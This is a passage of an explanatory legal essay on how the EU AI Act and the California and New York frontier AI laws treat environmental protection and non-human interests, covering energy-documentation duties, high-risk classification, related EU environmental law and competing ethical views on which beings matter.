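# Environmental protection and non-human interests in the EU AI Act and in the California and New York frontier AI laws

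## The three laws, and what it means to protect an interest

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the principal laws on the most capable AI models in Europe and the United States. Each defines which harms count, and companies' duties follow from those definitions. The EU Act's first article lists environmental protection among its aims. The two state laws measure catastrophe in deaths, serious injuries and dollars of property damage, and do not mention animals or ecosystems in those measures. AI could plausibly harm both. A model might help someone make a poison that also kills wildlife, or a faulty control system might empty a chemical tank into a river.

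### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions apply in stages. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the rules on scope. The Act binds "providers", which develop AI and put it on the EU market, wherever they are based, and "deployers", the businesses and public bodies that use AI systems in their work. It does not cover military, defence or national-security uses, or AI whose sole purpose is scientific research.

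This scheme imposes no duties on most AI systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, estimated while preparing the proposal that 85% of them would be unregulated. Apart from a short list of bans and some labelling rules, the Act's main provisions fall into two separate tracks.

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk based on what they are for. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety legislation already regulates, such as a toy, a lift or a medical device (Annex I), or because its use appears on a list covering eight sensitive areas (Annex III). That list includes screening job applicants, scoring credit, assessing asylum claims and running the supply of water, gas or electricity. Even quite simple software can be high-risk if it does one of these jobs. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must have a risk management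 system in place, control the quality of the data, keep logs, provide for human oversight and register the system in an EU database.

The Act has a separate track for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, based on what a model can do. It treats a model as a component that becomes an AI system when a user interface is added, so one company's product can fall under both tracks. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, roughly the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text of the rule, presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the Commission can designate other models too. Providers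 of models in this class must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*.

The Act states those duties in a few lines, and the Code of Practice, which the Commission released in July 2025, turns them into detailed procedures for testing, documentation and reporting. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the binding duties remain those in the Act. A signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while a company that doesn't sign, as Meta said it wouldn't, must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, says the Code gives signatories a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply. But Article 55 attaches that presumption only to harmonised standards, which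 are formal European technical standards.

The two tracks' timetables have since diverged. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The proposal tied the start of the high-risk rules to the arrival of those standards, with a final deadline, but the adopted text sets fixed later dates. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) gives 27 July as the day it entered into force, six days before the Annex III rules would have begun to apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the Annex III rules and 2 August 2028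 for the rules on AI in Annex I products.

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. These have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Nobody could enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, when the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, gained the power to demand documents, examine models, require corrective measures and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities share the work of enforcing the bans and the labelling rules, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. As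 of December 2026, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still a year or more away.

### The California and New York laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a frontier model. A frontier model is a foundation model (a broadly trained, adaptable AI model) whose training takes more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

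The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* sorts the law's requirements into four groups. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they identify, mitigate and govern catastrophic risk, which is roughly mass casualties or a billion dollars of property damage from certain kinds of AI incident. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report before they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against staff who disclose catastrophic risks. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

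New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments adopted California's definitions of a frontier model and of catastrophic risk almost word for word. They also removed an annual independent audit requirement and a ban on deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

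New York remains stricter on some points. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can add reporting requirements. The Attorney General brings the penalty cases. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that a large developer also violates the law if it fails to follow its own published framework.

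The California and New York laws work mainly through disclosure. Developers must explain how they handle catastrophic risk and report when something goes wrong, but neither law now forbids them from releasing a dangerous model. The EU Act imposes a stronger duty by directly requiring providers to mitigate systemic risk, though it defines the harms differently.

Congress has not overridden either state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In 2026 the White House released a legislative framework and the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement. None of the three is a statute (Broadband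 Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

Two members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 for developers above the same 10^26 threshold. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act do. On 19 November, one of the bill's sponsors published an outline that would let more protective state laws stand. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, found the question of federal preemption still open on 2 December. In January, it passes to a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses.

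### What it means to protect an interest

A protected interest is something that a law sets out to keep from harm, such as health, property or, in some laws, the environment. In ethics the word "interest" has a narrower meaning, under which a being has interests if things can go better or worse for it. Legislators can therefore protect a cathedral without supposing that it has a welfare, and they may leave mice unprotected even though mice plausibly have one. The term "non-human interests" covers the interests of animals and, on some views, of other living things, of ecosystems, or of AI systems if any are sentient.

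How much a law does for such an interest depends on the answers to three questions:

1. Does the law name the interest?
2. Does a duty attach to it?
3. Does the interest count for its own sake, or only through its value to people?

Whether a law names an interest is the easiest thing to check, but naming can also mean the least. An interest may appear in a definition that triggers obligations, or only in a purpose clause, which states what the law is for. A purpose clause guides courts and regulators when they interpret the rest of the text, but by itself it doesn't oblige companies to do anything. The European Commission's *Article 1* mentions environmental protection in a purpose clause.

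A duty attaches to an interest when someone must act on harm to it, for example by testing for it, reducing it or reporting it. These duties vary widely in strength. Mitigation comes before the damage and reporting after it. A commitment in a voluntary code binds only the companies that sign, and compliance with a duty that carries no penalty depends on goodwill.

Whether a law protects an interest for its own sake is the hardest question to answer from its text. Protection is direct when the law treats harm to an animal or an ecosystem as harm in itself. It is indirect when the law protects animals or nature only because harm to them also hurts people or their property, or because it results from the same events that harm people. Older animal laws show the difference. Under a malicious-mischief statute, a man who maimed his neighbour's horse committed an offence against the neighbour, but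 he was free to maim his own horse. An anti-cruelty statute protects both horses. One test is whether the law would still recognise a harm if no person lost anything. This test applies to the text rather than to the legislators' motives, since they may have banned cruelty to animals because they feared that cruel people would go on to harm other people.

Christopher Stone's 1972 legal article *Should Trees Have Standing?* considers a factory that pollutes a stream. A landowner downstream could sue, and the court would weigh his losses against the polluter's costs. Any damages went to him, and nobody had to spend them on the stream. Stone proposed giving natural objects legal rights, with guardians to sue for them, so that courts would count the injury to the stream itself and the remedy would benefit the stream.

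### Who or what counts

The question about an interest's own sake rests on an old dispute in ethics over which things matter morally in themselves. Most views in that dispute fall into four positions.

Anthropocentrism holds that only humans matter for their own sake. Immanuel Kant taught that we have no direct duties to animals, but should treat them kindly because cruelty to animals hardens us towards people. The lawyer William Baxter applied this view to pollution policy in *People or Penguins* (1974), arguing that damage to penguins is irrelevant unless people care about penguins. Anthropocentrism can still support strict environmental law, because people need clean water and stable fisheries, and many love wild places. Its critics cite a thought experiment that Richard Routley published in 1973, in which the last human alive spends his final hours destroying every plant and animal he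 can reach. If only humans matter, he does nothing wrong, which most people find hard to accept.

Sentientism extends moral concern to every being that can feel, above all to beings that can suffer. Its best-known statement is Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975), which argued that equal suffering deserves equal weight regardless of species. On this view, moral concern cannot depend on reason or language, since infants lack both and we still think their pain matters. Plants and rivers cannot feel, so they matter only for how they affect beings that can.

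Biocentrists hold that a living thing can matter morally even if it feels nothing. Paul Taylor argued in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that every organism has a good of its own, which it pursues by growing, repairing itself and reproducing, and that we can harm a tree by thwarting that good. Sentientists deny that a good of this kind gives anyone a moral reason to protect it, because nothing can matter to a tree if it has no experiences.

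Ecocentrism, which goes back to Aldo Leopold's *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), places value in wholes such as species, food webs and the land as a community. Leopold judged actions by whether they preserve that community's integrity, stability and beauty. The view has faced two lasting objections. Tom Regan, who defended the rights of individual animals, called it "environmental fascism" because it seems to allow sacrificing individuals for the good of the whole. Harley Cahen argued in 1988 that an ecosystem has no goals to frustrate, and that its apparent stability is a by-product of organisms pursuing their own goals.

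Suppose a factory tank leaks and the chemical kills every fish along twenty kilometres of river. An anthropocentrist counts only the harm to people: the anglers, the families who drink the water, a village that sold the catch, and perhaps people far away who were glad to know the river was there. On this view, the factory repairs most of the harm if it cleans up, restocks the river and compensates them. If the same deaths had happened in a valley that nobody used, visited or cared about, the anthropocentrist would see no harm to repair.

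For a sentientist, the harm is to each individual fish, so ten thousand deaths are worse than a hundred, slow suffocation is worse than a quick death, and restocking does nothing for the fish that died. This view assumes that fish can suffer, which some biologists dispute. In experiments published in 2003, Lynne Sneddon and colleagues injected acid or bee venom into the lips of rainbow trout. The fish rocked from side to side and took longer to start feeding again, and some rubbed their lips on the gravel. Brian Key has answered that fish lack the brain structures that produce pain in humans, so such behaviour could occur without any feeling. The behavioural evidence seems strong enough to take seriously the possibility that fish suffer, but it does not settle the question.

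For a biocentrist, the harm does not depend on that dispute, because a fish has a good of its own whether or not it feels pain. A biocentrist would also count the insect larvae and water plants that the chemical probably killed. An ecocentrist asks whether the food web held and whether the population will recover. On this view, the same number of deaths does slight damage if fish return from the tributaries within a few years, and immense damage if the dead fish were the last of their species.

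Ecocentrists and sentientists can even disagree about whether the death of the fish was bad on balance. Norwegian authorities have poisoned whole rivers with rotenone, a plant-derived chemical that kills fish, to get rid of a parasite that was destroying wild salmon stocks. An ecocentrist can regard this as repairing the river. A sentientist has to count the death of every poisoned fish as a harm, and may or may not think the later salmon justify it. Protecting "the environment" can therefore leave individual animals unprotected.

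## Environmental protection as an aim of the EU AI Act

Under Article 1(1), the AI Act aims to improve the EU's internal market, promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI and support innovation. It also aims to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and "fundamental rights enshrined in the Charter, including democracy ...". The Charter is the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which has the same legal rank as the EU treaties.

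This list includes the environment only as an example of a fundamental right, next to democracy and the rule of law. The Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs in which legislators explain their reasons, repeat this wording with small changes. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 1* is nearly identical. Recital 2 lists environmental protection with people, companies, democracy and the rule of law, and recital 8 treats all the protected goods as public interests.

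Digital Watch's *EU AI Act*, which compares the drafts side by side, shows that the European Parliament's version of recital 1 listed the environment separately from any reference to the Charter. The final text moved it into the phrase about Charter rights. This change matters because the Charter's provision on the environment is weaker than that phrase suggests.

### Article 37 of the Charter

Article 37 of the Charter requires the EU to build a high level of environmental protection into its policies, in line with sustainable development. It does not give individuals a right to a clean environment or a stable climate. The Charter distinguishes rights, which people can invoke in court, from principles, and its official explanations give Article 37 as an example of a principle. Under Article 52(5), a principle takes effect through the laws and decisions that implement it, and courts may consider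 it only when they interpret those measures or rule on whether they are lawful.

A family living beside a polluted river therefore could not sue the polluter for breaching Article 37. They would have to sue under another law, and could then ask the court to interpret that law in the light of Article 37. Courts can also review whether legislation is compatible with Article 37. In *Associazione Italia Nostra Onlus* (2016), a case about building plans for an island in the Venice lagoon, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether an exception in the directive on environmental assessment was compatible with the Treaties and the Charter, and upheld the exception.

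Article 37 mostly restates duties that the institutions already had under the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Article 11 TFEU requires them to integrate environmental protection into all EU policies, including AI policy. Article 191 sets the goals of EU environmental policy, among them preserving and improving the environment, protecting human health and using natural resources prudently. It also contains the precautionary principle and the rule that polluters should pay. These provisions bind the legislators but leave them wide discretion over how much protection to write into any one law.

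The legislators adopted the AI Act under the Treaty's articles on the internal market (114) and data protection (16), not the one on the environment (192). This helps explain why the Act resembles a product-safety law. They were still able to add environmental duties because Article 114 requires the Commission to base its internal-market proposals on a high level of environmental protection.

It is hard to tell from the Act's wording whether it values the environment for its own sake. Recital 6 describes AI as a tool for people, with human well-being as its ultimate aim, and on that basis the environment matters because people depend on it. But Article 191 of the Treaty lists the quality of the environment separately from human health, so damage to an ecosystem can count even if nobody falls ill.

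The term "human-centric" does not settle the matter either. The Commission's expert group on AI used it in its 2019 ethics guidelines, where it also asked developers to treat "other sentient beings and the environment" as stakeholders. Recital 27 of the Act, which summarises those guidelines, keeps the idea that AI should be environmentally friendly and benefit all human beings but omits other sentient beings. Article 1(1) of the Act does not mention Article 13 of the Treaty, which concerns animal welfare.

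### The amendments that Parliament lost

The environment was a minor theme in the Commission's 2021 proposal, appearing mainly as something AI could help with and as a subject for voluntary commitments (Ebert, Alder, Herbrich and Hacker, 2024, *AI, Climate, and Regulation*). The Council, which represents the member states, kept to that approach in December 2022. Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 was far more ambitious. *The European Parliament's amendments to the AI Act* (Gailhofer, Führ and Gröger, 2023), from the German environmental research institute Öko-Institut, gives the fullest account of that position and covers the changes article by article.

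Parliament wanted several of the Act's main procedures to take environmental harm into account. A system used in critical infrastructure would have been high-risk if it posed a significant risk of environmental harm. Providers of any high-risk system would have had to identify, assess and reduce foreseeable environmental risks throughout the system's life, and warn users about uses that could harm the environment. Deployers would have had to cover environmental effects in their fundamental rights impact assessments. Developers of foundation models would have had to show that they had reduced environmental risks and document those they could not remove.

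Other amendments would have required high-risk systems to have logging functions that recorded their energy consumption and allowed someone to calculate their resource use and environmental impact. Developers of foundation models would have had to include similar functions and design the models to use less energy and produce less waste. Article 4a set out a general principle that all AI systems should be sustainable and environmentally friendly, but Parliament attached no binding requirements to it.

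Critics objected that measurement would be too complicated and would burden small companies most. AlgorithmWatch replied in *Magazine #3* (2023) that easy-to-use methods already existed for tracking energy, emissions and water. Gailhofer and colleagues agreed, noting that large cloud companies already gave customers energy and emissions figures and that the developers of Bloom, an open-source language model, had published its energy use. The objection looks weak for large developers, who pay for electricity directly or through their cloud supplier, but stronger for a small company that builds on someone else's model.

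Gailhofer and colleagues objected instead that Parliament had left the list of high-risk uses almost unchanged, so most of the new environmental duties would have fallen on systems that were high-risk for unrelated reasons. A company selling software to screen job applicants would have had to assess its effects on nature, while a company selling a system to run an industrial plant might not have had to. They proposed using existing environmental laws to identify the dangerous cases, such as the Seveso Directive on major chemical accidents and the directives on industrial emissions and water. Their objection applies even more strongly to the final Act.

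In the final negotiations, which ended in December 2023, Parliament, the Council and the Commission dropped most of Parliament's additions, including the general principle, the explicit environmental risk assessments and the duty to log energy use. Ebert and Herbrich observe that the negotiators also strengthened the provisions on fundamental rights and listed environmental protection as one of those rights. On this account, the phrase in Article 1(1) is part of what Parliament got in exchange for the duties it gave up.

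### From a stated aim to a duty

The EU AI Act names environmental protection as one of its aims, but this protects the environment only if it changes what companies must do. In EU law a stated aim sometimes does, because the Court of Justice interprets a provision by its wording, its context and the purpose of the law that contains it.

A 2004 case about mechanical cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea shows how much purpose can matter in interpreting a law. The Habitats Directive required authorities to assess any project "likely" to have a significant effect on a protected site. The Court read "likely" in light of the precautionary principle and held that authorities must assess a project unless objective information rules out a significant effect, a much stricter test than "likely" suggests.

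But the Habitats Directive already contained a duty to assess harm to nature, and the Court used the aim to decide how far that duty reached. A court cannot use an aim to add a duty that legislators left out or to override clear wording. Recitals carry even less weight. In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court held that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the articles that follow it.

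Neither Article 27 nor Article 40 of the AI Act requires a company to make its system environmentally sound, although *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) says they require AI systems to align with goals such as environmental protection and energy efficiency. Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights, and the harms they must examine are harms to groups of people. The relevant part of Article 40 sets out what the Commission must request from standards bodies.

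Ebert and Herbrich make a more careful case, starting from existing duties. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which Article 3(65) defines partly by their effects on fundamental rights. If "fundamental rights" has the meaning Article 1(1) seems to give it, both duties already cover environmental harm.

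Article 37 is not a fundamental right in Charter doctrine, but neither are democracy and the rule of law, which appear only in the Charter's preamble. The drafters might have misclassified Article 37, but they are unlikely to have made the same mistake about two basic principles in the same phrase of Article 1(1). On this argument, they more plausibly gave "fundamental rights" a wider meaning for the purposes of this Act. Without that meaning, little would remain of the "high level of protection" in Article 1(1). Recital 48 offers some support, since it refers to a fundamental right to a high level of environmental protection, to be considered when assessing the severity of harm.

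The drafting history, however, suggests that the negotiators did not want Article 9 to give providers a duty to address environmental risk, because they removed the reference to it that Parliament had added. Ebert and Herbrich respond that the deletion should not be decisive, because risk assessment is central to the Act and the negotiators added the environment to the definition of the Act's aims at the same time. A second objection is that the Act's definition of a serious incident lists harm to the environment separately from breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, which would be odd if the drafters thought that one included the other.

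The wording of Article 9 leaves room for the wider reading, but few providers are likely to adopt it unless a regulator or court tells them to. Courts will probably not consider the question for high-risk systems until after December 2027, when the first rules for those systems start to apply. Even then, outsiders might learn little. Ebert and Herbrich note that the provider of a high-risk system must document how its risk management works, but need not include the results of the assessment in the required file.

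### The tests for high-risk status and market surveillance

Other parts of the Act leave less room for environmental protection. Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a system on the Annex III list as not high-risk if it does only limited work, such as a narrow procedural task, and poses no significant risk of harm. The official text of the 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex summarises this as harm to the "health, safety or fundamental rights of persons". A risk to a wetland would therefore not keep a system in the high-risk class unless it also threatened people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

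Under the conditions in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 7*, the Commission can add a use to Annex III only if the use falls within an area already on the list and poses a risk of harm to health and safety or an adverse impact on fundamental rights. These conditions omit the words "of persons", so Ebert and Herbrich's reading could in theory let the Commission act on environmental grounds. But none of the eight areas concerns nature, and several of the factors the Commission must weigh refer to people, such as how many a system could affect and how much they depend on it. Parliament's draft would have made harm to the environment a ground for adding a use.

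Article 79 covers market surveillance, the work of national authorities that investigate products already on sale and can order their withdrawal. It takes the concept of a "product presenting a risk" from the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, whose definition includes risks to the environment. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, narrows the concept to risks to the health, safety or fundamental rights "of persons". Article 82 leaves limited room for action on environmental risks, because an authority that finds a high-risk system compliant can still act if the system threatens "other aspects of public interest protection". The authority must first have evaluated the system under Article 79.

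The 2026 amendments confirm this focus on people. Many systems are high-risk because they are "safety components". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. A component also qualifies if its failure would endanger either. A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes products that need an outside safety assessment solely because of other kinds of risk. Its examples concern radio interference, but the wording seems broad enough to exclude a product that needs assessment only for environmental reasons.

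The amendments left Article 1(1) unchanged, but the first recital of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) restates the AI Act's aims as protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, without mentioning the environment. The omission may just be for brevity, but it suggests that the drafters did not regard the environment as one of the Act's main concerns.

Under these tests, an AI system that controls a factory's chemical tank is not high-risk merely because a fault could kill the wildlife in a river. Chemical plants are not on the Annex III list. The system could still qualify through Annex I, for instance as a safety component of pressure equipment, because an explosion could injure workers or damage the building. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act*, a guide for energy executives written before the 2026 amendments, lists pipeline leak detection and the prevention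 of oil-well blowouts among the uses that may be high-risk. It also gives harm to people, property or infrastructure as the test. Better leak detection would protect wildlife too, but that benefit does not make the system high-risk.

### The duties that remain

Several provisions on the environment did survive the negotiations. They differ widely in what they require and whom they bind.

| Provision | What it requires | Force |
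|---|---|---|
| Article 53 and Annex XI | Providers of general-purpose models document each model's known or estimated energy consumption | Binding since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Providers of high-risk systems document the computing resources used in development, training, testing and validation | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 51 and Annex XIII | The Commission considers the computation used in training, which energy consumption can help to estimate, when deciding whether a model has systemic risk | A criterion for classification, with no duty to save energy |
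| Article 40(2) | The Commission asks standards bodies for work on resource use and energy-efficient models | Binds the Commission to ask; companies may choose whether to use the standards |
| Article 95(2)(b) | The AI Office and member states encourage codes of conduct that cover environmental sustainability | Voluntary for companies |
| Article 112 | The Commission reviews progress on energy standards and on voluntary codes | Binds the Commission to report, first by August 2028 in the 2024 text |

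Only the two documentation duties bind companies, and neither requires them to use less energy. The documentation for high-risk systems does not have to include an energy figure, so anyone who wants one would have to estimate it from the computing resources. Annex XIII uses energy as a rough measure of how much computation went into a model, and therefore of how capable the model may be. It is not an environmental rule, and it counts energy the same way regardless of how the energy was produced.

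The energy duty in Annex XI has the most force, but according to Ebert and Herbrich, it covers only the energy used to develop a model. It leaves out inference, the computing that happens each time someone uses the model. A single answer takes little energy, but a popular model produces so many that inference can eventually use far more energy than development. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026) calls the omission a problematic loophole. As a partial remedy, Ebert and Herbrich suggest that the technical information providers must already give to companies building on their models could reasonably include the computing power that inference requires. Anyone who also knew how often people used the model could then estimate the total.

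The duty does not cover water, and open-source models are mostly exempt unless they have systemic risk. The energy figures go to the authorities under confidentiality rules, not to the public. This leaves businesses that use a model with little information about its energy use. *VERA* (2026), which presents a dashboard to help institutions check language models against the Act, notes that a business using an openly released model may have no direct way to observe the energy that went into it. The dashboard measures only the energy consumed by its own test runs, which the paper says is not a complete measure of environmental impact.

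Ibrahim, Zaidan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and its green blind spots*, catalogued the environment-related provisions across the Act's articles and annexes. They found a tension between the EU's constitutional commitment to environmental protection and these provisions, which are often modest and non-mandatory and are scattered across procedural duties. They propose shared standards covering a system's whole life cycle and monitoring after it goes on sale, without changing the risk categories. This would be easier than reopening the list of high-risk uses, but the systems most dangerous to nature might still fall outside the strictest rules, a problem the Öko-Institut identified.

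### What has happened under these duties

The duty to document energy use has already caused a dispute. The documentation form in the voluntary Code of Practice has an entry for training energy, but a provider can mark the figure as not available if it lacks critical information from its computing or hardware supplier. In October 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. He argued that this exemption violates the binding text of the Act (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

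The complaint seems well founded. Where data are missing, Annex XI allows an estimate based on the computing resources used. Developers must track those resources anyway, because the threshold for systemic risk depends on them. Ebert and Herbrich describe a simple method: multiply the hours of chip use by the manufacturer's stated maximum power. The resulting estimate is crude, but far more useful than a blank entry. For a training run of 10 million chip-hours at 700 watts, the method gives an upper limit of 7 gigawatt-hours for the chips. On average in the EU, cooling and other overheads raise a data centre's total consumption to about 1.6 times that of its computing equipment, which would bring the figure to about 11 gigawatt-hours.

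The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026). The Commission had told Lagodinsky that its role was only to decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. Anjinho asked the Commission to justify that position and to address the energy exemption specifically, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. She closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) describes the outcome as encouragement, and an Ombudsman cannot order the Commission to change the Code.

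The Commission has started work on how to measure AI's energy use. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) reported in April that the Commission was consulting developers until 15 May. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes the underlying study, which covers inference as well as training and may lead to an energy and emissions label for AI. Article 53(5) already allows the Commission to set binding methods for calculating the energy figures in Annex XI. Binding methods would let regulators compare models, which is difficult while each provider chooses its own method.

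Progress on standards has been slow. Article 40(2), as quoted by Arcep (2025), the French communications regulator, calls for work on AI systems' "resource performance", including the energy that high-risk systems consume over their lifetimes. The Commission has requested this work, but *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guidance page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says that the standards bodies have not yet delivered it, so the detailed requirements for documenting resource use remain undefined. The 2026 amendments added another request to Article 40(2), but it is meant to help companies comply with several laws at once.

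The same German page lists guidelines and checklists on sustainable AI for companies, some supported by the environment ministry, but does not name any completed code of conduct under Article 95. The Commission's first reviews under Article 112 are more than a year away. They could matter more than the codes, because in them the Commission must consider whether binding measures on energy-efficient models are necessary.

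### Harm from what AI does

These provisions all concern the resources that AI consumes, so they don't cover most of the harm that an AI system could do to an ecosystem through its behaviour. The Öko-Institut distinguishes direct effects, such as the electricity used in training, from indirect effects, which depend on how people use a system and what it does for them. It gives the example of farming software that recommends too much nitrogen fertiliser because its data are poor or its goals are badly chosen. The excess can wash into rivers, feed algae and leave too little oxygen for fish. The software might use very little power, so a report on its energy use would not reveal this harm.

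Some indirect harm arises even when a system works as its users intend. Ebert and Herbrich cite an investigation into Microsoft's efforts to sell AI to ExxonMobil for finding oil and gas, and note that the Act does not address the greenhouse gas emissions from such uses. Consumer products raise the same issue on a larger scale, though the effect on any one customer may be tiny. The European Environment Agency's *Artificial intelligence and sustainable consumption in Europe* observes that AI increasingly influences online purchases, and warns that without adequate governance it could reinforce resource-intensive ways of living.

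The Act also presents AI as a way to help the environment. Article 59 lets developers in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under official supervision, reuse personal data for certain projects in the public interest, including projects to protect biodiversity or reduce pollution. This makes some of these projects easier but does not require anyone to check whether other AI systems harm biodiversity.

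### Whether other EU laws fill the gap

One defence of the AI Act is that it is a product-safety law and that the EU already has extensive environmental law, which applies whether or not AI caused the damage. This defence is fairly strong for the chemical tank. A large chemical plant needs a permit under the rules on industrial emissions. If its tank empties into a river, the 2004 Environmental Liability Directive can require the operator to repair significant damage to the water and to protected species and habitats. The operator must restore the river itself even if no neighbour has lost money, much as Christopher Stone wanted. Repeating these rules in the AI Act might add little.

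The defence is weaker for the company that built the faulty control system. Environmental liability falls on the plant's operator, and mostly after the damage. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, for products sold from 9 December 2026, but it compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not for the loss of wild fish. The operator might recover some of its costs from the developer under their contract. Still, no rule clearly requires the developer to test in advance for harm to the river, the kind of duty Parliament had proposed for high-risk systems.

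The main law on AI's own consumption is the Energy Efficiency Directive, which requires data centres in the EU with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year. It sets no binding EU-wide targets for efficiency or renewable power, though Germany has added national ones. DCNews' *UE pune presiune pe giganții tehnologici să se alinieze politicilor ecologiste*, relaying a Politico report from September 2026, reports that only 36% of sites disclose the required data. Large data centres will have to display an A-to-G sustainability rating from August 2027, and the Commission plans to propose minimum standards in spring 2027.

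The figures that operators do report are hard for the public to use because the Commission publishes them only in aggregate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*, describes how Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, challenged this secrecy under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. The directive also does not cover data centres outside Europe, where developers train many of the models that Europeans use.

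Avosetta, a network of environmental lawyers, reported that the EU adopted hardly any new environmental legislation between January 2025 and April 2026 and tried to soften some existing measures. Several of the EU's proposals were still before Parliament and the Council. If the EU's other environmental laws weaken, there is less reason to rely on them in place of the AI Act.

Diffuse harm is the hardest kind for these laws to address. A shopping assistant that persuades millions of people to buy slightly more involves no industrial permit or identifiable spill. The closest fit may be the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess systemic risks. Ebert and Herbrich cite scholars who argue that these risks include risks to the climate, but the Digital Services Act would not apply to an assistant outside such a platform.

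## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The AI Act has one broad duty that concerns the effects of AI rather than the resources it consumes. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. This duty already applies, so if the definition of systemic risk in Article 3 covers damage to an ecosystem, these providers must act before the damage happens.

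### The definition in Article 3(65)

The official text of the Act's definitions, the European Commission's *Article 3*, combines several conditions. A systemic risk must:

1. be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models;
2. have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole;
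3. be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that build products on a model and the people who use them.

The requirement that a systemic risk be linked to high-impact capabilities probably excludes the most risks. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises whenever a developer releases a more capable model. If only the leading models pose a risk this year but dozens pose it next year, it could stop being systemic in the legal sense, even though the harm has become easier to cause.

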